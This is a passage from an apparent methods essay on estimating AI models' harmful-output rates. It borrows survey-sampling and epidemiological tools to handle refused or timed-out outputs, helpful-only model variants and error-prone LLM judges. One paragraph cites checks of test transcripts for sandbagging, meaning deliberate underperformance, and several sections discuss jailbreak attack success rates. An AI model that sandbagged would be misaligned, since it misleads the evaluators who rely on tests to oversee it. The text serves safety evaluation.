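Timeouts are different because they depend on the output. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a short harmless reply half the time and a long harmful one otherwise, and only the long replies hit the time limit. Every missing output for this prompt is then harmful, but if the evaluator retries under the same limit until a reply arrives, every follow-up will be harmless.

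Raising the token or time limit lets long replies finish, but it may change what the follow-up measures. If the product has the same limit as the test, the evaluator should label the shortened text instead of raising the limit. If only the test has the limit, raising it measures the right quantity as long as the model has no information about the limit. Some agents track a budget, and with a larger one they may plan differently or take extra steps, each of which is another chance to do harm.

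Starting again with a higher limit also introduces a bias. In the example, half of the fresh attempts would produce the short harmless reply, although every failed attempt would have produced a harmful one. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the unfinished text and letting the model continue from there. For an agent, the evaluator also has to restore the state of its environment.

### Retrying a refused prompt

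If an evaluator is measuring harm per attempt, a refusal needs no follow-up because it is already an observed harmless output. Retrying after refusals can greatly raise the measured rate. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time, answers it harmfully 5% of the time and answers it harmlessly 5% of the time. Its harmful-output rate is 5% per attempt. If the evaluator retries until the model answers, the refusals drop out and the rate becomes 5/(5 + 5), or 50%.

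Adding a second prompt, one that the model always answers harmlessly, shows that retrying doesn't give harm among answered prompts either.

| Method | Calculation | Rate over the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, refusals harmless | (5% + 0%)/2 | 2.5% |
| One attempt each, refusals left out | 5/(10 + 100) | 4.5% |
| Retry each prompt until answered | (50% + 0%)/2 | 25% |

Leaving refusals out gives the first prompt little weight, because the model seldom answers it. Retrying gives both prompts equal weight.

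The 25% would describe users who retry after every refusal and stop at the first answer. It also estimates how often the model's answers would be harmful if it never refused, but only if the answers it withholds would be harmful as often as the ones it gives to the same prompt. That assumption is hard to believe if the model refuses precisely when its answer would be dangerous.

Rewording the prompt may get an answer sooner, but the answer will be to a different question. Similarly, a surveyor who can't get people to state their income and asks about their rent instead has not followed up on the income question.

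### Models trained not to refuse

Developers can also get answers to refused prompts by giving them to a version of the model that was not trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests on several "helpful-only" snapshots, which have no safeguards or other harmlessness training, alongside snapshots with safety training and the final release candidate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a helpful-only model's results on a test of whether AI agents can run influence campaigns. Some outside researchers alter a model themselves to get the answers it refuses to give.

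In survey terms, a helpful-only model is a different respondent, like a neighbour who answers the questionnaire for someone who won't come to the door. It is still worth testing, because if the released model refuses a prompt every time, retries won't produce an answer, and worst-case bounds can be as wide as the 3.5% to 68.5% in the earlier example. A helpful-only variant answers many more of the same prompts, with no change to their wording. It comes from the same development process as the released model, so it probably has most of the same knowledge. It also resembles what an attacker would have after training the refusals out of a stolen or public model. If the evaluator defines the estimand as what the model would write without its harmlessness training, the variant is the right model to test.

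Replacing the released model's missing answers with the variant's is a problem because harmlessness training probably also affects the answers a model does give, for instance by making it leave out dangerous details. The variant may therefore write a harmful answer where the released model would have written a guarded one if it had answered.

Suppose a released model answers 400 of 1,000 prompts, 40 of them harmfully, and refuses 600. The evaluator gives a random 120 of the refused prompts to the variant, which answers 60 harmfully. The 1946 formula gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The evaluator then gives the variant the 400 prompts that the released model answered, and it answers 80 harmfully, twice as many as the released model did. If the variant also doubles the harmful rate on refused prompts, the released model's true rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 ×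 25% = 19%. The standard error doesn't reflect this 15-point gap. Running the variant on answered prompts is a useful check because a large difference shows that the two models aren't interchangeable, but a small difference is only mildly reassuring, since they could still differ on the refused prompts.

An overestimate may be acceptable in a capability test, because the tester is looking for an upper limit. But the variant can also produce an underestimate if it is an early snapshot, less capable than the finished model, or if it still refuses or holds back. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary that quotes the card, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The sample mixed transcripts from the final snapshot, a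 helpful-only one and two partly trained ones, so an evaluator would need the helpful-only model's separate refusal rate to check whether it is a good stand-in.

Testers sometimes receive substitute outputs from a model they did not choose. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 mid-task. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response. The testers reported one comparison for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and another that included Opus 4.8's contributions. A safety evaluator who missed the log event would have mixed the two models' harmful-output rates.

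Fable 5 has a closer match in Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work, and Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted. For a test of the model alone, trusted partners with access to Mythos 5 could reasonably follow up by re-running the blocked prompts on it, although Mythos 5 may still refuse some prompts itself.

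### Learning from the number of attempts

Survey statisticians have also tried using the answers of hard-to-reach people to estimate the answers of people who never reply. Records of who replied at which attempt are called callback data.

Alfred Politz and Willard Simmons proposed a version in 1949 that needed only one visit. As Houseman explains, the interviewer asked each person whether they had been at home at five other randomly chosen times. Someone at home for two of the six times, counting the interview, got a weight of three, to stand for similar people whom the interviewer had missed. The weights remove the bias only if everyone has some chance of being found at home and cooperating, which is not true of people who always refuse.

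A simpler approach assumes that people who never reply resemble those who replied last. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* that this can give a badly wrong estimate. They analysed a mail survey about the 2020 US presidential election in which 1,312 people replied to the first invitation, 495 replied to later ones and 2,085 never replied. Turnout was 87.9% among the first group and 81.9% among the second. The official turnout of 66.4% implies that only 42.4% of the people who never replied had voted. Treating them like the late repliers gave a turnout estimate of 84.2%, and adjusting for age, education and other characteristics under the missing-at-random assumption gave 80.6%.

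Two rounds of replies aren't enough on their own to determine the true rate. For a yes-or-no question, Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, count five unknowns: the true rate, and the chances of a reply at each of two calls for people whose answer is yes and for people whose answer is no. The data provide only four numbers, the counts of yes and no at each call, as shares of the people called. Miao and colleagues add the missing constraint by assuming that the answer affects willingness to reply equally at both calls. In the turnout survey, this means that if voters' odds of replying to the first invitation were three times those of non-voters, the same was true at the second.

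With that assumption, Li and colleagues estimated turnout at 66.5%, almost exactly the official figure. But the 95% confidence interval was 54.8% to 78.1%, and another version of their estimator gave 61.1%. The assumption can't be tested with the data, and one close match to a known figure is limited evidence that it will hold elsewhere.

The same statistical model could in principle estimate how often the AI's answers would have been harmful had it answered, with retries in place of calls to survey respondents. Suppose that the answers to any given prompt would be either all harmful or all harmless, and that the evaluator tries each of 1,000 prompts at most twice.

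| Result | Harmless if answered | Harmful if answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at the first attempt | 400 | 100 |
| Answered at the second | 80 | 80 |
| Refused twice | 20 (unseen) | 320 (unseen) |

The evaluator sees the four counts in the top two rows and knows that the AI model refused 340 prompts twice. Of the 660 answers received, 180 (27%) are harmful. Half of the answers received at the second attempt were harmful, and assuming the same for the 340 refused prompts gives an overall rate of 35%. The statistical model of Miao and colleagues gives 50%, which is correct. It works here because the AI model answers each harmless prompt with a probability of 80% and each harmful one with a probability of 20%, at both attempts.

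Retries have an advantage over repeat calls to people, who may remember earlier calls and lose patience. If each retry starts a fresh conversation, the language model's chance of answering a given prompt stays the same. But its answers to that prompt may be harmful on some attempts and harmless on others, whereas a person either voted or didn't. If the evaluator has turned the randomness off, a retry will usually repeat the first refusal.

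Prompts that the model always refuses are a more serious problem. Suppose 400 prompts are harmless and 400 harmful, with the same chances of an answer as before, and another 200 are innocent requests that contain an alarming word and never get an answer. The true rate is 40%, but the callback model estimates 60% because it attributes nearly all the extra refusals to harmful prompts.

With a language model, the evaluator can check this by continuing to retry. After 20 attempts, nearly all of the first 800 prompts have an answer, and about 205 prompts overall remain unanswered. Worst-case bounds then put the rate between about 40% and 60%, without assuming anything about how the chance of an answer depends on harm. To narrow the range further, the evaluator would have to find out what the model would write in reply to prompts it never answers.

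## Judge errors on yes-or-no labels

Following up on missing outputs does not correct wrong labels. To treat the two problems separately, we assume for now that no outputs are missing and that the judge labels every one.

### Why the errors don't average out

Survey theory often treats measurement error as noise around the true value. In the model that Sharma and Singh use, the recorded value for person i is yᵢ = Yᵢ + uᵢ, where Yᵢ is the true value and uᵢ is an error with mean zero and variance σᵤ². In a spending survey, for example, some people overstate their spending and others understate it. Over a large sample the errors nearly cancel, so the average stays unbiased, but its variance rises from S²/n to (S² + σᵤ²)/n.

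A yes-or-no label can't fit this model. A harmful output has a true value of 1, so any error on it is a subtraction. A harmless output has a true value of 0, so any error on it is an addition. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the average error is −(1 − Se) on harmful outputs and 1 − Sp on harmless ones. Over a set of outputs with a harmful-output rate of θ, the bias is

bias = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se).

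Setting this to zero and solving for θ gives the only rate at which false alarms and misses cancel:

θ = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp).

The judge overstates the harmful-output rate when the true rate is below this break-even rate and understates it when the true rate is above. The judge in the opening example had 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so its break-even rate is 0.05/0.35, or 14.3%. Of the 300 answers it labeled, 20% were harmful, which is above the break-even rate, and it flagged only 18%.

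In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of 48 harmful outputs, but its estimate of the harmful-output rate was close to the true rate because the true rate happened to be near the classifier's break-even rate. Its sensitivity of 27% and specificity of 95.5% give a break-even rate of 5.9%, and the true rate was 4.6%. On a set of outputs that were 20% harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would have flagged about 9%.

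### A joint model of non-response and measurement error

Sharma and Singh treat non-response and measurement error together, which correspond to failed runs and a faulty judge in an evaluation. They start from the 1946 estimator and add an auxiliary variable with a known population average, such as income in a survey of spending. Their estimator is a weighted mix of the 1946 estimate and a version of it that is scaled up if the sample's average income is below the population average and down if it is above. With the best weights, it is as precise as a regression estimator, which the next section covers.

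All of this reduces variance. The method does not correct for bias from measurement error, because errors with a mean of zero do not bias the 1946 estimator.

The paper's worked example uses data on household spending and income. The 1946 estimator has a mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) of 13,313.58, of which measurement error contributes 1.03 and non-response 2,553.84. Sharma and Singh conclude that non-response matters more. But measurement error could hardly have mattered in this example, because its variance is only 36, compared with about 377,000 for spending itself.

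In Sharma and Singh's model, measurement error adds variance that shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the bias from a judge's errors stays the same size.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the usual correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let p be the share of outputs that the judge flags. It consists of the harmful outputs that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

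p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

For the 300 answers in the opening example, this is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1)/0.65, or 20%, which is the true rate.

The denominator, known as Youden's index, measures how well the judge separates harmful from harmless outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. At 0, the flags contain no information about θ and the formula divides by zero. An index below 1 increases the sampling error. If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the variance of the corrected estimate is p(1 − p)/[n(Se + Sp − 1)²]. The standard error for the 300 answers is then 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for a perfect judge.

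Evaluators usually have to estimate sensitivity from m₁ harmful outputs and specificity from m₀ harmless ones, using human labels. A small error in p changes the corrected rate by 1/(Se + Sp − 1) times as much. For a small error in the sensitivity the factor is −θ/(Se + Sp − 1), and for the specificity it is (1 − θ)/(Se + Sp − 1). If the three samples are independent, the variance is approximately

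Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)².

With 50 human-labelled outputs of each kind, the standard error for the 300 answers rises to 5.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%.

A small validation sample can easily account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity from only 32 people.

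### Rare harms

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. The measured rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms.

Judge errors also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If a model update doubled the true rate to 0.2%, the reported rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. An evaluator could easily mistake that increase for noise.

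The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true harmful-output rate of 0.1% if the evaluator uses the exact specificity, 99%. An estimate of 99.1% gives a corrected rate of 0.21%, and an estimate of 98.9% gives a rate slightly below zero. Even with human labels for 9,900 harmless outputs, the specificity estimate would have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the harmful-output rate.

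*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) describes the same difficulty in an antibody survey. The test was positive for 1.5% of participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. It had given 3 false positives among 371 samples known to be negative. Accounting for uncertainty about the test widened the interval to between 0.20% and 3.50%. The study team then gathered results from another 2,953 negative samples.

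### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. This can happen by chance even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. In the rare-harm example, the judge would flag about 11 of 1,000 outputs on average, including 10 false alarms. About 35% of such evaluations would produce fewer than 10 flags and so give a negative estimate.

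A rate cannot be negative, so many researchers replace negative estimates with zero. This biases the results upward, because it raises estimates that are too low and leaves the ones that are too high unchanged. In the example, the estimates average 0.10%, the true rate, before truncation and about 0.20% after it.

In simulations from *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021), truncated estimates were too high when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. Without truncation, the bias stayed below 0.2 points.

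Researchers who use AI judges have already begun setting negative corrected rates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, using a model to decide whether two review comments are similar. The model's specificity was 91/94, so the corrected share of similar pairs would be negative whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The researchers set the share to zero in those cases.

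Setting a negative estimate to zero matters little for a single published figure if the confidence interval is reported with it. It matters more when an evaluator averages over many harm categories or models, because the upward biases don't cancel. The evaluator should average the untruncated estimates, even if some are negative.

### How many human labels, and which ones

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges. The paper estimates the share of correct answers, but the same mathematics applies to the share of harmful outputs.

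Lee and colleagues calculate their confidence interval with the variance formula above, adjusted for small samples. If a judge makes no mistakes on 50 harmless outputs, its estimated specificity is 100% and the specificity term in the variance is zero, even though a judge with a false-alarm rate of several percent could easily produce the same result. They therefore add one correct and one incorrect label to each human-labelled group before calculating the error rates. For a 95% interval, they also add about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the main sample, then shift the centre of the interval slightly.

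They also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between harmful and harmless outputs. When the judge is fairly accurate, the shortest interval comes from a ratio of about

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

For the judge in the opening example, this means about 65 harmless and 35 harmful outputs per 100. In the rare-harm example, it means 29 harmless outputs for each harmful one. The formula requires rough error rates, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

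An evaluator doesn't know which outputs are harmful until people have labelled them. Using the judge's flags to choose which outputs to label distorts the estimated error rates. If people label only flagged outputs, every harmful output they find is one the judge caught, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If unflagged outputs also had a chance of selection, the evaluator can correct the distortion by weighting each labelled output by the inverse of its selection probability. The evaluator can also use outputs that people labelled for an earlier evaluation, but the judge may have different error rates on those.

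Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test outputs, 200 human labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions each. At all but a few of these rates, ordinary confidence intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate.

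They also used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Given such wide intervals, an evaluator might do better to ignore the judge and estimate the rate directly from the human labels. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches for the same number of human labels and an unlimited number of judge labels. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of output, it reduces the variance only within a certain range of true rates:

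| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

Harmful-output rates often fall below these ranges. In the rare-harm example, the corrected estimate has about 13 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Estimators that combine the human labels with the judge's scores in other ways can do better, as the next section explains.

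### When the judge's accuracy changes

The main advantage Lee and colleagues claim for the correction is that it stays unbiased under "distribution shift", when the share of harmful outputs differs between the human-labelled set and the outputs under test. For example, if half the human-labelled outputs are harmful, 93% of the flags from the judge in the opening example are correct. On the 300 answers, of which 20% are harmful, only 78% of its flags are correct. An evaluator who applied the 93% figure to those answers would overestimate the harmful-output rate. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of harmful outputs, so the evaluator can apply those instead. In a simulation with a true rate of 50%, Lee and colleagues varied the share in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%, and theirs was the only estimator tested that stayed unbiased.

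This holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of outputs. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and instructions for both sets. But a judge may make more errors on some outputs than on others. If it has 95% specificity on short answers and 80% on long ones, its overall specificity depends on the share of answers that are long.

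Two systems with the same true rate can get different measured rates even when the judge is equally accurate on both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the sensitivities and specificities in the table. The last row shows the result of correcting both rates with the judge's average sensitivity (83%) and specificity (77%).

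| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Rate the judge reports | 46% | 60% |
| Rate after a shared correction | 38% | 62% |

When two models share a correction, the estimated difference between their harmful-output rates is (p_A − p_B)/(Se + Sp − 1), where p_A and p_B are the shares of each model's outputs that the judge labels harmful, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The correction therefore enlarges any gap caused by judge errors along with any real gap. For example, it can widen a false gap of 14 points to 23.

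The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence of such differences in practice. In one earlier study, two judges often labeled a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another, a judge flagged responses that contained only special markers and no text.

Fiedler (2026) tested shared corrections on real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen before correction and 33 points lower after the shared correction, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Youden's index for this judge was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting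 each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model's answers gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

Checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between the models is useful, but a shared correction can still mislead when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference in Mistral Large's index included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and index separately for each model, and making weaker claims when the index is low or differs between models. The errors may differ in size for harm judges, since the test used exam answers, but the correction formula would still amplify them.

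*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether AI agents become less safe when they can draw on memories of earlier work. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the safety judge, and a person checked its labels on 855 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response written with memory and one without. The judge's specificity was 95.5% without memory (737 of 772) and 83.5% with it (566 of 678). Its sensitivity was 95% without memory and 99% with it.

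These counts show what would happen if an evaluator measured the judge's error rates on the responses written without memory and applied those rates to both conditions.

| | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |
| Judge's raw labels | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
| Corrected with the no-memory error rates | 9.7% | 32.0% | 22.3 points |

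The correction works for the responses it was based on and removes very little of the error from the others. Memory makes these agents less safe, but the corrected figures double the size of the effect.

If the evaluator knows what affects the judge's accuracy, Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity within each group of outputs, correcting each group's rate, and combining the results. Each group needs enough human labels of its own. Errors may also differ between outputs from the first run and a follow-up, which a later section covers.

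### Audits of safety judges

Audits of safety judges against human labels have produced very different error rates. Some published rates also use the wrong denominator, and evaluators shouldn't use them in the correction formula. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio-language model safety, checked its judge on 500 outputs. It reports a false-negative rate of 3 out of 500 (0.6%), but only 186 of the outputs were harmful, so the correct rate is 3 out of 186 (1.6%).

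The difference is larger in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how a request's language and tense affect model safety. It reports false-negative and false-positive rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, both as shares of all 270 outputs checked. The other published figures imply that about 194 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful outputs and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The study describes its attack success rates as lower bounds for this reason. That is true of the outputs it checked, about 72% of which were harmful, but the judge would overstate harm for any model or language with a true rate below its break-even rate of about 50%.

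*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check on responses to harmless prompts. A majority vote of judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses as harmful, 7.8 times as many as people did. The judges tended to flag harmless text with sensitive vocabulary, and they missed subtle harm presented as information.

The table gives the error rates from these audits and the break-even rate that follows from each.

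| Audit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, OpenAI classifier | 27% | 95% | 6% |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, harmless prompts | 58% | 77% | 36% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 95% | 95% | 48% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 87% | 50% |
| *SARSteer* | 98% | 86% | 89% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 99% | 83% | 94% |

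All but one of these judges would overstate harm in a model with a true rate below 35%, but this does not hold for all judges. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For the judge Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was about 14 to 1 or 20 to 1, depending on the instructions, and it fell to about 5 to 1 when the instructions included examples. Changing the prompt can therefore invalidate an earlier estimate of a judge's error rates. One judge's safety filter also refused to label many of the bad responses, so its missing labels were related to harm.

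The mistakes often follow a pattern. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were responses that refused the request and then discussed the topic harmlessly, such as by explaining the danger. Such errors would overstate the harmful-output rate of a model that tends to refuse in this way. Accuracy may also depend on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harms such as violence. The paper measures how consistently judges agree with themselves and each other, which is weaker evidence about accuracy than a comparison with human labels.

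The worst results for judges come from tests of jailbreaks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these outputs. These were unusually hard cases, though, because one judge had already flagged every output. The other judges would probably do better on a full set that included plain refusals.

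The researchers correct each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs the judge missed. The researchers can't estimate how many it missed because nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge had not flagged. In the rare-harm example, the method would give 0.09% rather than 0.10%. With a judge that misses half of all harmful outputs, it would give half the true rate.

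False alarms also accumulate when an evaluator counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several attempts. A judge with 99% specificity and independent errors has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless outputs. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the precision correction moved its success rate from the highest to the lowest.

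### Disagreement among human labellers

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, but people often disagree about harm. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 in *Structured Visual Narratives* and 0.69 between the two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*.

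When harm is rare, percentage agreement can be high even if raters often disagree about which outputs are harmful. If two people each mark 10 of 1,000 outputs as harmful, with only 5 in common, they agree on 99% of the outputs. But they disagree on 10 of the 15 that either of them marked, and kappa is only 0.49.

If the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test, the corrected rate estimates how often these labellers would call an output harmful. That may be what the evaluator wants if the labelling rules match their definition of harm. Under the rules for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, labellers judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could mark an output as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. An evaluator interested in real-world danger would need different labels.

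Human labelling errors distort the corrected rate more when the labelled set has a different share of harmful outputs from the test set. Suppose the labelled set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs, and the labellers miss 25 of the harmful ones, so they mark 525 outputs as harmless. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 5 of the truly harmless outputs and, if its errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors, about 22 or 23 of the 25 they missed. Its false-alarm rate therefore appears to be 5.2% instead of 1%. If the evaluator uses this judge on a model with a true harmful-output rate of 1%, the judge flags 1.9% of outputs and the corrected rate is about −4%.

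Asking a second person to review only the cases where the judge and the first labeller disagree can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Any label the second person changes will then match the judge's, while mistakes that the judge and the first labeller share will stay in the data. To avoid this, the evaluator can have the second person relabel a random sample of all the outputs, including those where the two agreed.

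## Judge scores as auxiliary information

The Rogan–Gladen correction treats the judge's label as a measurement of harm and adjusts for its errors. If people have labelled a random subsample of the outputs, an evaluator can instead treat the human labels as the measurement and the judge's label as an auxiliary variable, a value available for every output. The judge's labels then only help to show whether the human-labelled outputs are typical of the rest. Errors in the judge's labels make the estimate less precise but need not bias it.

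Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, none of them missing, and the judge flags 800. People label a random 500 of the outputs, and their labels are correct.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 451 | 456 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Using the judge's labels as the measurement gives a harmful-output rate of 8.0%. The human labels alone give 25/500, or 5.0%, with a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. But the judge flagged 8.8% of the human-labelled outputs and only 8.0% of all outputs. The subsample therefore contains, by chance, slightly too many flagged outputs, so 5.0% is probably a little high. The estimators below all lower it, by different amounts.

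### The difference estimator

Let p be the share of all outputs that the judge flags, pₛ the share it flags in the human-labelled subsample, and yₛ the share of that subsample that is harmful. The difference estimator starts from the judge's rate and adds the average gap between the human and judge labels:

θ̂ = p + (yₛ − pₛ) = 8.0% + (5.0% − 8.8%) = 4.2%.

To prove that it is unbiased, let πᵢ be the probability that the sampling plan selects output i for human labelling, and let Lᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The general form of the estimator is

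θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/N) Σ (Lᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Jᵢ),

where both sums run over all N outputs. With equal probabilities, this is the formula above. Over repeated draws of the subsample, only the Lᵢ change, and each one averages πᵢ. Each term in the second sum therefore averages Yᵢ − Jᵢ, which gives

E(θ̂) = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − Jᵢ) = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ = θ.

The judge's labels cancel, so the proof needs no assumption about their accuracy. The judge's specificity can differ between short and long answers, and the estimate would be unbiased even if every label were reversed. The proof does require that every output has some chance of being labelled by a person, and that the judge's labels don't depend on which outputs people labelled.

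Evaluators can easily break that last condition. Suppose an evaluator rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees well with the 500 human labels, then uses the same 500 labels in the estimator. The judge now makes fewer errors on those outputs than on the others, so the correction is too small. If the judge matches all 500, the correction is zero and the estimate is the judge's raw rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this "double-dipping". In the paper's tests on housing prices, double-dipping made confidence intervals too narrow, and they missed the true value too often. The evaluator can avoid this by tuning the judge on separate labels. Another solution is cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the labelled outputs into parts and, for each part, measures the errors of a judge tuned only on the other parts.

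### Ratio, regression and calibration estimators

The ratio estimator multiplies the judge's overall rate by the number of harmful outputs per flag in the subsample:

θ̂ = p × yₛ/pₛ = 8.0% × 25/44 = 4.5%.

The generalized regression estimator (GREG) adjusts the human-labelled rate by a slope, β̂, from a regression of the human labels on the judge's labels:

θ̂ = yₛ + β̂(p − pₛ).

For yes-or-no labels, the slope is the harmful share of the flagged outputs minus the harmful share of the unflagged outputs. Here it is 20/44 − 5/456 = 0.44, and the estimate is 4.6%.

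Calibration reaches the same figure by changing the weights. Deville and Särndal (1990) set out the approach in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, and it became widely known through their 1992 article. Each labelled output starts with a weight of 10,000/500 = 20. The evaluator then finds new weights that are as close as possible to the old ones but reproduce known totals for the whole set. The old weights give 880 flagged outputs and 9,120 unflagged ones, but the true totals are 800 and 9,200. The new weights are therefore 800/44 = 18.2 for flagged outputs and 9,200/456 = 20.2 for the rest. The weighted number of harmful outputs is 465 out of 10,000, or 4.6%.

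This matches the regression estimate because, as Andersson and Thorburn explain, minimising a squared distance between the old and new weights yields the GREG estimator. With separate groups, such as flagged and unflagged outputs, it also matches post-stratification, which weights each group's harmful-output rate by the group's size. Calibration can also use more information. For example, an evaluator who knows how many outputs the judge flagged and how many were in each language can choose weights that match both sets of totals.

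The ratio estimator gives all 500 labelled outputs a weight of 18.2. This lowers the weight of the unflagged outputs too, although they were under-represented and should have been given a higher one.

All of these estimators have the form

θ̂ = yₛ + λ(p − pₛ)

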